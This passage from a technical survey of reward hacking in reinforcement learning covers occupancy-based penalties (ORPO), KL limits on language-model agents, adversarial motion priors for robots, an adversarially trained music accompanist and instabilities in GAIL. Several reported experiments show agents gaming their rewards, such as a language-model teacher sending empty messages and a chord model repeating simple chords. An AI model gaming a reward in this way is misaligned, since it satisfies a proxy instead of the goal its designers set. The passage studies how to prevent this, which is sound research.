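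Besides traffic and glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues used three environments. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out the political consequences. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy rewards it for standing on a sprinkler square that makes every tomato appear watered. In the third, a language model trains on a small learned reward model, while a larger one stands in for the true reward.

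They tried each penalty at a range of weights, with five training runs per weight. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) and the standard deviation across runs at the best weight.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
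| Action KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| State-only KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State-only χ² | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
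| State-action χ² | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| True reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

The strongest evidence for penalising occupancy comes from the glucose task. Policies trained with either action penalty ended slightly below the base policy, whereas the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the action penalties again made almost no difference, and every occupancy penalty helped.

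Traffic is less favourable to occupancy penalties. Both action penalties improved greatly on the base policy, and state-action χ² did only slightly better than they did. State-only χ² scored −2.18, barely above the base policy and well below either action penalty. State-only KL had a good median of −1.34, but its standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. The theorem covers state-only penalties when rewards depend only on the state, but the results suggest that even then a designer shouldn't assume every occupancy penalty will work.

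The case for χ² over KL is also mixed. It made a large difference with the tomatoes, where state-action χ² scored 9.17 and state-action KL 6.86. In the pandemic simulator the best score of all came from state-only KL. For the language model the medians were close, but χ² was steadier. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the χ² runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12 to 54 per cent, because one of the five had hacked the reward. (The next section describes a music system for which a KL penalty also proved insufficient.)

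In the tomato column, state-action χ² beat the policy trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward must therefore not have reached the best policy, so the true-reward row is not a strict upper bound.

A more serious limitation is that the table reports the best weight for each penalty, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer would not have. Other weights can perform much worse. In traffic, halving the best weight for state-action χ² left the median at −1.35 but raised the standard deviation to 30, and halving it again lowered the median to −54. In the glucose simulator, the largest weight gave −113, much worse than the base policy's −72.6. That weight equalled σ, which is enough at any correlation according to the theorem, and a policy that truly maximised the objective could not have done worse than the base policy. The loss presumably comes from the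 approximations in training.

### When no weight works

Tuning the weight λ can help only if some value of λ works. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four grid worlds, each with a loophole in its reward. For every random seed, they trained three policies. The *frozen* policy learned in a safe version without the loophole and then stopped learning. The *hacking* policy learned from the flawed reward, and the *desired* policy learned from the true one. They then looked for any positive λ at which an ORPO-style objective, with the frozen policy as the base, would rank the desired policy above the other two.

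The penalty weight λ must be small enough that the desired policy's extra reward exceeds its penalty for moving away from the base policy, and large enough to offset the hacking policy's larger reward. Suppose the desired policy gains 0.8 on the flawed reward at a distance of 1 from the base, measured as the square root of χ², and the hacking policy gains 1.4 at a distance of 2. The desired policy beats the base policy if λ is below 0.8. It beats the hacking policy if λ is above 0.6, since the hacking policy gains 0.6 more but is 1 further away. Any λ between 0.6 and 0.8 meets both conditions.

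If the hack is instead at a distance of 1.5, it still gains 0.6 more than the desired policy but is only 0.5 further away, so λ must exceed 1.2, and no weight meets both conditions. If the hack is at least as close to the base as the desired policy, no weight, however large, will put the desired policy ahead. The penalty measures only how far a policy has moved, and a large improvement can require as much movement as a hack.

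The table gives the percentage of ten seeds for which a workable weight existed. The trained networks assign a value to each action, and Opryshko and colleagues turned these values into policies in two ways. *Softmax* makes higher-valued actions more probable, while *ε-greedy* picks a random action with 5 per cent probability and the highest-valued action otherwise.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
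|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no seed had a workable weight under any version. In Absent Supervisor, where a forbidden short cut goes unpunished while nobody is watching, every seed had a workable weight under softmax, but at most half did under ε-greedy. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how random the policies are. Even when every seed has a workable weight, the same weight may not work for all of them.

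These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a heavy enough penalty ranks the frozen policy above the hacking one. Here, such a penalty ranks the frozen policy above the desired one too. The theorem also implies that a policy that gains 1.4 on the proxy at a distance of 1.5 can be worse than the base policy only if the correlation is below 0.36, so the lack of a suitable λ is mainly a problem with weak proxies.

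The test ranks three finished policies and does not train anything with ORPO. A real run could settle on a fourth policy that falls short of the desired one but improves on the frozen one, and the ranking test would not reveal it. A weight that works in the ranking also does not show that training would find the desired policy.

The two papers report opposite results on nearly the same tomato task. Laidlaw and colleagues raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17, while Opryshko and colleagues found a workable weight for at most 30 per cent of seeds. The results differ partly because one group trained policies and the other ranked them, but the base policies probably matter more. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their base policy on the true reward, then made one action in ten random to leave room for improvement. The best policy was therefore close to the base policy, since it only had to drop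 the random actions. In most applications nobody could build such a base policy, because training it requires the true reward. The frozen policy used by Opryshko and colleagues had been trained in a different version of the environment, and its skills carried over only imperfectly.

Opryshko and colleagues filter what the agent learns from instead of holding it near a policy. Before learning from a new experience, their agent forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from it, scores both forecasts with its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all seven of their tasks. But it needs starting data that contain no hacks, and in Tomato Watering it worked only when they also gave the agent a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really wet,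 help that ORPO did not have.

### What a poor base policy costs

By a corollary of the bound, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the base policy's shortfall minus the guaranteed gain. The learned policy is therefore nearly optimal whenever the base policy is nearly optimal and the guaranteed gain is non-negative. With a poor base policy and a small guaranteed gain, the learned policy can still be almost as poor under the theorem.

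The pandemic results fit this pattern. The base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used, and it scored −12.26. A policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The best penalised policy scored −10.24, closing about a fifth of that gap, compared with more than four fifths in traffic and glucose. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but much better lockdown policies may differ too much from what governments did.

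A base policy whose average actions are accurate can also be a bad one to stay close to if its variance is so small that it gives even slight deviations very low probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines base policies that output an average action and a variance around it. For two such policies with equal variance and average actions 0.1 apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 5 at a variance of 0.001. The experiment changed only the variance of a base policy whose average actions achieved 60 per cent of optimal performance. As the variance shrank, the KL term and the size of the policy's updates grew explosively, and returns fell or stopped improving.

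### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to a person

In four of the five ORPO environments, the base policy was itself trained to imitate a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller, past pandemic strategies or example answers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy kept close to an imitator may not stay close to what the imitator copies.

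Their first point is about KL divergence itself. Suppose the careful driver never stops on the slip road, and a network trained on her merges gives stopping a probability of 0.001. The driver's divergence from the network is only about 0.001, so the network is an excellent imitator by the usual standard. An agent that copies the network exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the driver, because the agent sometimes stops and she never does. Training an imitator on recordings penalises it heavily for ruling out what the driver did, but only slightly for leaving a little probability on what she would never do.

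Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and from then on predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the reward above all else. The variant's program is only slightly longer, and no amount of data gathered before the event can lower its weight relative to the original's.

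If the extra code takes 20 bits, the imitator assigns the twins a probability of about one in a million. Once the event occurs, an agent can adopt the twins' behaviour with a one-off KL increase of about 14 *nats* (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and almost no further increase, however long it continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

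They looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral as the student, and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. A light one failed to restrain the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and one heavy enough to restrain it also stopped it from learning anything. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

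With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, another empty message was the likely continuation and added little KL. The 10-nat agent did the same less consistently. When a second language model compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL over an episode.

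Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer. If they are right, the agent is further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. Their estimate is an informed guess, since nobody can compute the human probabilities. The experiment also does not test one step of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking policies being simple to describe, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. Cohen and colleagues add that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full effect.

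Replacing KL with χ² would penalise the one-off switch much more heavily. When an agent is certain to do something the imitator does one time in a million, the KL divergence is about 14 and χ² is about a million. But χ² is still zero for an agent that reproduces the imitator's mistakes. ORPO's guarantee has the same limit because it compares the agent with the cloned driver, which may already do things that the person would not.

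Cohen and colleagues suggest changing the imitator instead. Their *pessimistic* imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any still-plausible model of the demonstrator. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the demonstrator's true behaviour is among the plausible models, the agent's KL divergence from the demonstrator cannot exceed its KL divergence from the imitator, so a limit on the second also limits the first. In theory, the requests for help become rare over time. No computer could carry out the calculation over all plausible models that the scheme requires, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test when the paper appeared.

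## Adding a realism score to a task reward in robots and music

ORPO derives its penalty from a theorem. Character animators had already combined a task with a discriminator more simply, by adding two rewards:

total reward = w_task · task reward + w_im · imitation reward

The reference is usually a dataset, such as recordings of people moving, and the designer sets the two weights by hand.

### What the weights do

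The careful driver on the slip road accelerates in 30 per cent of merges, brakes in 10 per cent and holds her speed in 60 per cent. Suppose the designer adds a task reward of 1 for accelerating and 0 otherwise, and retrains an ideal discriminator after every small policy update. Training settles when every behaviour the agent still uses earns the same total reward. The table shows how often the agent then accelerates for each imitation reward. The first two rewards are used in GAIL and its variants, and the third in the motion work described below.

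| Task weight ÷ imitation weight | Logit | −log(1 − D) | 1 − (1 − D)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 34% | 39% |
| 1 | 54% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | over 99% | 100% |

If the imitation weight is too large, the agent copies the driver and almost ignores the task. Too large a task weight makes the agent behave almost as if there were no discriminator, so it can again exploit any flaw in the task reward. For the logit, each behaviour's frequency is exactly proportional to the driver's frequency times e^(ratio × task reward), where the ratio is from the first column.

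In the middle row, the same weights can have very different effects under different formulas. As the agent's use of braking approaches zero, D for braking approaches 1. The logit and −log(1 − D) grow without limit, so the agent always brakes some of the time. The third reward never exceeds 1, so a moderate task reward is enough to make the agent give up both braking and holding speed.

### Adversarial motion priors

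Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) used this sum in *AMP* (*adversarial motion priors*) to make simulated characters perform tasks in the style of recorded human movement. The task reward might measure progress towards a target, while a discriminator trained on motion clips supplies what they call the style reward.

Motion capture records how a body moved but not the muscle forces that moved it, so the discriminator compares transitions from one state to the next. Its inputs are the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. They include nothing about the task, so the same clips can be used for many tasks without labels.

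AMP changes GAIL's discriminator in two ways. First, it replaces the logarithmic loss with a *least-squares* loss, because the logarithmic version can leave almost no gradient to learn from once the discriminator is confident. The network learns to output a score d of 1 for transitions from the clips and −1 for the character's own. If a transition has frequency p in the clips and q in the character's behaviour, the best score minimises p(d − 1)² + q(d + 1)², which gives

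d = (p − q) / (p + q) = 2D − 1

An ideal score d is therefore D on a different scale. The reward is 1 − 0.25(d − 1)², with negative values set to zero, and for an ideal discriminator this equals 1 − (1 − D)². A movement can lose at most 1 point of style reward per step, however strange it is, whereas ORPO's χ² penalty keeps growing with the occupancy ratio. AMP's style reward is therefore a weaker safeguard when the task reward gives large rewards for strange behaviour.

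The second change is a *gradient penalty*. If the discriminator's score slopes at a real sample, the policy can follow the slope past the real data and then have to come back, which makes training oscillate. Peng and colleagues therefore add the squared slope at real samples to the discriminator's loss. This penalty mattered more than any other component they tested. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws. The choice of features also mattered. When joint velocities were left out, a character meant to roll sometimes learned to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead.

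The task reward and the realism score each had a weight of 0.5 in every task, and each policy trained with PPO on 100 to 300 million samples. The discriminator also trained on transitions from earlier rounds so that it wouldn't overfit to the latest batch.

In one task, a humanoid had to move in a given direction at a speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. With clips of walking, jogging and running, it achieved 0.90 of the maximum return and changed gait as the target speed rose. With only walking clips it achieved 0.46, because it never ran, and with only running clips it achieved 0.63, because it could not move slowly enough. The reference clips therefore limit how well the agent can do the task, as a poor base policy does in ORPO.

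Within that limit, the agent can combine behaviours that no recording shows together. In another task, the humanoid walked to a target and punched it, although every clip showed only walking or only punching. After Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up, the humanoid also learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards, which none of the clips showed.

To measure imitation alone, they dropped the task reward and trained characters on one clip at a time. They compared the results with *motion tracking*, which rewards a character for matching the recorded pose at each moment. After they aligned the timing, tracking had the lower average pose error on 18 of 20 motions. The error for walking was 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 with AMP, and for a back-flip it was 7.6 with tracking and 15.0 with AMP. AMP did better on a spin and a side-flip. On a front-flip, the character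 trained with AMP learned to shuffle forwards without falling and never flipped.

Tracking is therefore usually more accurate when there is one right movement to copy. AMP's advantage is that nobody has to choose which clip the character should follow at each moment. Peng and colleagues also report that the policy tends to imitate only a small part of a large and varied dataset, a failure known as *mode collapse*.

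### What later robot work keeps, changes and drops

Several humanoid projects in 2026 kept the AMP discriminator. *RoboStriker* (2026) uses it to keep a boxing robot's movements human-like, with AMP's target scores of 1 and −1 and the same kind of gradient penalty. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors*, chose it over tracking a recording frame by frame, which can make the robot less stable because its proportions, joint limits and ground contact differ from a person's. *ADP* (2026) keeps the loss and the penalty but gives the discriminator longer windows of data about the motion's dynamics instead of single transitions.

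A second group changes what the discriminator compares. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (ADD; Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) returns to tracking but replaces its hand-tuned reward. A tracking reward normally adds up separate errors in position, rotation and velocity, each with its own weight. ADD instead gives the whole list of errors to a discriminator. The only positive example is a list of zeros, meaning a perfect copy, and the negative examples are the character's actual errors. The reward is −log(1 − D).

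If the character's feet are accurate but its hands are not, the discriminator can best recognise the character's behaviour by its hands, so the reward shifts towards correcting them. With a single positive example, the discriminator could learn to output 1 at exactly zero error and 0 everywhere else, which would give the policy no guidance. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by applying the gradient penalty to the character's errors instead of the real sample. They report that a simulated humanoid and a simulated robot tracked motions as well as they did with hand-designed rewards. The method requires a particular target pose at each moment, so the policy cannot choose among clips as it can with AMP.

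*Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) trains humanoids with the same ADD reward but uses the reward's gradient as well as its value. The simulator is differentiable, so the training algorithm can pass gradients from the discriminator back through the simulated movement to the policy. Contact with the ground can make those gradients unstable, and the paper's main contribution is a way to stabilize them.

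*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) keeps the adversarial training but uses a *diffusion model* as the discriminator. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from examples. Its error in predicting the noise indicates whether a transition came from the dataset.

*Score-matching motion priors* (SMP), by contrast, drop the contest. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, train a diffusion model on the motion data once and then freeze it. To score a ten-frame piece of the character's movement, they add noise, have the model predict that noise, and compute

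reward = exp(−w · prediction error)

The model's prediction tends to be accurate for movements like those in the data, so the reward is close to 1 for these movements and close to 0 for unfamiliar ones. Adding a lot of noise lets the model guide movements that are far from the data but loses fine detail, whereas adding a little makes the score sensitive to small faults such as jitter. Mu and colleagues therefore average the error over three noise levels and add the resulting reward to the task reward, as AMP does.

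Designers can reuse the frozen model for many policies and no longer need the original recordings, whereas AMP normally trains a new discriminator for each policy. Mu and colleagues trained one model on more than 20 hours of motion in 100 styles and report movement quality comparable to that of adversarial methods. Training a policy with SMP was slower on a task in which the character had to reach a location while walking with high knees: 600 million samples took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 hours with AMP. The comparison is uneven because the SMP model covered all 100 styles, while AMP's smaller discriminator covered only one.

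*ExpertGen* (2026) compares its method with SMP and applies the same idea to short sequences of robot actions. In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) also learn the reward before training the policy. *NIL* (2025) replaces the discriminator with comparisons to video from a generative model.

A drawback of a frozen score is that, unlike a co-trained discriminator, it can't lower the reward for behaviour that has become too common. This may matter little for a walking robot that repeats one good stride, but a music agent that always plays the same few chords is a poor partner.

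### An accompanist that repeats simple chords

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, studied a model that plays chords while a person plays a melody. At each sixteenth-note step, the model chooses what to play based on the notes and chords so far, before it receives the person's current note.

The policy first learned to predict the chords in a collection of pop and folk songs. As with behavioural cloning, it got little practice recovering from wrong guesses, because published songs contain few mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets the policy practise on its own output, but requires a reward for good accompaniment.

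The main reward is for *coherence*, or how well the chords fit the melody. One set of networks measures how closely a melody and a chord sequence match, and another estimates whether the two belong to the same song or were paired at random. The policy hacked this reward by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any tune. The reward already included a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a policy that alternates between two chords never incurs it.

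Wu and colleagues address this problem with *generative adversarial post-training* (GAPT), which adds a discriminator that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in the songs. The discriminator's reward, −log(1 − D), is given once for the whole sequence, so it can reflect a lack of variety that can't be seen in any single chord. This reward, the coherence reward and the rule-based penalties have equal weight.

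The discriminator receives only the chords, and the coherence reward measures whether they suit the melody. When Wu and colleagues also gave the discriminator the melody, harmony and diversity both fell. They suggest that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords, which made its task too easy and its reward less useful.

### When to update the discriminator

If the discriminator learns too quickly, it confidently rejects everything the policy produces, and the policy can't tell which changes would help. If it changes constantly, the policy has to pursue a moving target. GAPT deals with both problems in two phases:

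1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updates once after every five policy updates.
2. After that, it updates only when its reward to the policy, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. Otherwise it stays frozen.

A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, while a D of 0.5 would give only 0.69. In the second phase, the discriminator therefore waits until it rates the policy's chords as more likely real than not. Over 1,000 policy updates, it updated 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates. (Each discriminator update consisted of eight gradient steps.)

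The discriminator is therefore frozen for most of training, and a policy can over-optimise a frozen reward, as the car did when it accelerated in 98 per cent of merges. Here a sustained rise in the reward triggers another update, which limits how long the policy can exploit the old discriminator. The schedule worked, but Wu and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler one, so the threshold may not have been necessary.

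### Harmony and diversity

*Harmony* is the proportion of time steps with a melody note where the note belongs to the current chord. *Diversity* is the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct patterns among the chord sequences a system produces. The table gives results on test songs from the training collections and on songs from a separate collection, Wikifonia. ReaLchords is an earlier accompaniment system that Wu and colleagues retrained for comparison.

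| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of the discriminator, because the versions with and without it both keep a KL penalty and an entropy term, which rewards varied choices. Adding the discriminator closed about 82 per cent of the gap in diversity between the version without it and the original test songs, without lowering harmony.

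The gain in diversity is also much larger than the variation between training runs. Over three runs on the test songs, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. Harmony rose from 0.477 to 0.497, but this gain is less certain because GAPT's standard deviation was 0.017. With a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

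A policy could inflate the harmony measure by playing chords with many notes, but GAPT did not. Its chords averaged 3.18 distinct notes on the test songs, compared with 3.28 in the originals. Without the discriminator, the average was 3.00, which fits the description of the hack as playing simple chords.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not enough to prevent the hack, but their results show only that the one light penalty they used did not work. Its coefficient was 0.001, and it measured divergence from a separate model that sees the whole melody in advance. Earlier work had found that penalising divergence from the pretrained policy itself did not produce a good accompanist.

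Their tests of the reward weights show the risk of weighting realism too heavily. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony on the test songs from 0.497 to 0.456, below the score with no discriminator, and slightly reduced diversity. Doubling the coherence weight made almost no difference.

Removing the rule-based penalties had a much larger effect. The policy learned to produce sequences that broke the format for starting and holding a chord, even though the discriminator was still in use and such sequences should be easy to tell from real ones. One possible reason is that −log(1 − D) can't fall below zero. An obviously fake sequence loses the realism reward but gets no further penalty, so a large enough gain in coherence can make up for the loss. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1.

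### Playing with musicians

In simulation, the best system depended on the partner. When Wu and colleagues replaced the fixed melodies with a second model that had learned to adapt its melody to the chords, the chord policy trained only on prediction had the highest diversity and matched GAPT on harmony. Because the melody adapted, the chord policy had less need to recover from mistakes.

Twelve experienced musicians, most with more than ten years of practice on an instrument, then played with three unlabelled systems in an order that varied between participants. The systems were GAPT, ReaLchords and the policy with only prediction training. With each one, the musicians played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated on a five-point scale how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted, and how much control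 they felt they had.

GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control, but Wu and colleagues do not report a significant difference for the quality of the match. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". In the recorded sessions, GAPT scored 11.8 for diversity and ReaLchords scored 9.8, while the two were almost equal on harmony.

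The musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacks the discriminator, so their ratings do not isolate its effect. ReaLchords also had no entropy term and trained on only one of the three song collections. But on the fixed test melodies, ReaLchords was about as repetitive as GAPT without the discriminator. This suggests that GAPT's other changes added little variety and that the discriminator accounts for much of what the musicians noticed.

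## Why training oscillates, stalls or diverges

Wu and colleagues needed a schedule for GAPT's discriminator because two networks that train against each other can fail in ways that a single network learning a fixed task does not. In an *oscillating* run, the agent's performance keeps rising and falling. In a *stalled* run, the discriminator recognises the agent so reliably that all the agent's actions earn nearly the same reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. In a *diverging* run, the updates become so large that they ruin the policy, often beyond recovery. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help much with another.

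### Oscillation

Suppose the careful driver accelerates in 30 per cent of merges and the agent in 40 per cent. The discriminator's reward for accelerating starts at a neutral 0. In each round, the discriminator lowers that reward by 0.1 for every percentage point the agent is above the driver, or raises it by 0.1 for every point the agent is below. The policy then changes how often the agent accelerates by 10 percentage points per unit of reward. The table's last two columns show the same process when the discriminator first halves its old reward in each round, which pulls the reward back towards 0.

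| Round | Reward | Agent accelerates | Reward, with pull | Agent accelerates, with pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | −1 | 30% | −1 | 30% |
| 2 | −1 | 20% | −0.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 20% | 0.25 | 27.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 30% | 0.38 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 0.06 | 31.9% |
| 6 | 0 | 40% | −0.16 | 30.3% |

Without the pull, the agent matches the driver after one round, but the reward is still −1 because it reflects the earlier excess. The agent overshoots, the discriminator corrects too late in the other direction, and after six rounds both are back where they started. With the pull, the swings shrink by about 30 per cent per round. The cycle depends on the discriminator lagging behind the policy. In the earlier motorway example, an ideal discriminator recomputed its rewards after every update, and the agent settled on the driver's frequencies within ten updates.

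Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, study this interaction with control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering changing systems to a chosen state. They treat training as a *dynamical system*, a set of equations that give the rate at which each quantity changes. For a single state and action, let y be the agent's probability of taking the action, E the expert's, c the probability of the state and λ the weight on the entropy bonus. With D as the probability of "reference" (they use the opposite convention), their simplified equations are

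dD/dt = c · ( E/D − y/(1 − D) )

dy/dt = c · ( −log(1 − D) − λ log y − λ )

The system can settle only at an *equilibrium*, where both rates are zero. The designer wants it to settle where y equals E and D is 0.5.

Luo and colleagues use a fuller version of the equations, covering whole trajectories, to prove that standard GAIL with an entropy bonus has no equilibrium where the policy matches the expert. When D is 0.5 everywhere, the discriminator gives every action the same reward, so only the entropy bonus still influences the policy. The bonus rewards more varied behaviour than the expert's, so the policy drifts away even if it starts as an exact match.

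This result is limited as an explanation of oscillation, because a system with no equilibrium at the desired point could still settle at another one nearby. The problem also disappears when λ is zero, as Luo and colleagues note, though they keep the entropy term because it encourages exploration and reduces overfitting. Ho and Ermon used a λ of zero on all but one of their original tasks.

Their remedy is to add a term, called a *controller*, to each equation. The discriminator's controller is −k(D − 0.5), which pulls D towards 0.5 with strength k. The policy's controller cancels whatever would still move the policy at the desired point. They prove that the system with both controllers is *asymptotically stable*, meaning that it returns to the desired point if it starts close enough.

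The proof makes several strong assumptions. It considers one decision at a time, ignoring how an action affects later states. It treats training as continuous, although real updates are discrete, and lets each value of D and y change independently, although a neural network's shared weights prevent this. The simplified equations also do not require the agent's action probabilities to add up to 1, so even with λ at zero, y would keep rising at the desired point at a rate of c · log 2, and the policy's controller has to cancel that too.

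The biggest gap is that the theorem assumes a controller on the policy, which the algorithm omits. That controller contains the expert's action probabilities, which are what the agent is trying to learn, so Luo and colleagues keep only the discriminator's controller. They acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee even for a single decision. In their model, the policy's controller creates the equilibrium, and when it is present, small deviations die away even if k is zero. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the discriminator's controller to work alone, and the case for the practical method rests on experiments.

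In practice, C-GAIL subtracts (k/2)(D − 0.5)² from the discriminator's objective for every expert and agent sample. In the motorway example, the driver accelerates in 30 per cent of merges and the agent in 10 per cent. The best D for accelerating is 0.75 without the penalty, 0.71 when k is 1, and 0.57 when k is 10. The penalty makes the rewards smaller without changing their order, and the best D is still 0.5 when the two frequencies match.

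Luo and colleagues tested the penalty on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On the Ant task, plain GAIL scored 2,087 with a standard deviation of 187 across runs, while C-GAIL scored 2,411 with a standard deviation of 21. The expert scored 2,408. They also added the penalty to the data-efficient method of Kostrikov and colleagues, using four demonstrations and five runs per task. The range of oscillation shrank about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. By the end of training with the penalty, the agent's states were less than half as far from the expert's as without it on all five tasks.

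The gain in speed was less consistent. The iterations needed to reach 95 per cent of the final return fell from 510,000 to 60,000 on Hopper, but only from 430,000 to 410,000 on Walker2d. The penalty raised GAIL's average score in four of five Atari games and lowered it slightly in the fifth, Seaquest. Steadier training did not make C-GAIL competent at Pong, where it averaged 0.3 while the expert scored 21.

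Adding the penalty to a method with a diffusion-based discriminator lowered the average score on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207. This brought the agent closer to the expert's score of 4,228, although the change would look like a loss if imitation were judged by return alone.

A policy can also receive erratic rewards when it is not changing. Diwan and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk with AMP, paused the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the paused policy's movements varied widely between rollouts, though less so at later stages. Some of this variation may arise because a paused policy does not move in exactly the same way every time.

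### Stalling

Suppose the driver always joins the motorway at exactly 25 metres per second and the agent always joins at 26. A discriminator that reads speed precisely can separate them perfectly by outputting D = 1 at 25 and D = 0 at every other speed. The agent's merge is nearly right, but it earns no more than a merge at 35. If the agent tries 25.5, its reward doesn't improve, so the reward doesn't guide it towards 25.

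Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that an image generator can easily lose its training signal. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and so do the generator's images. Two such surfaces rarely line up, just as two curves drawn at random on a sheet of paper usually meet only at isolated points. They proved that when the surfaces don't line up, some discriminator classifies every sample correctly and has constant output around the samples, so its gradient gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

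Diwan and colleagues apply the argument to imitation. A body's joints and the laws of physics confine its movements to a small part of the discriminator's input space, so the policy's movements and the recorded ones may hardly overlap. Reinforcement learning does not use the discriminator's gradient directly, but it needs some actions to receive higher rewards than others. If every action receives the same reward c, the expected policy update is c times the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and so is the expected update.

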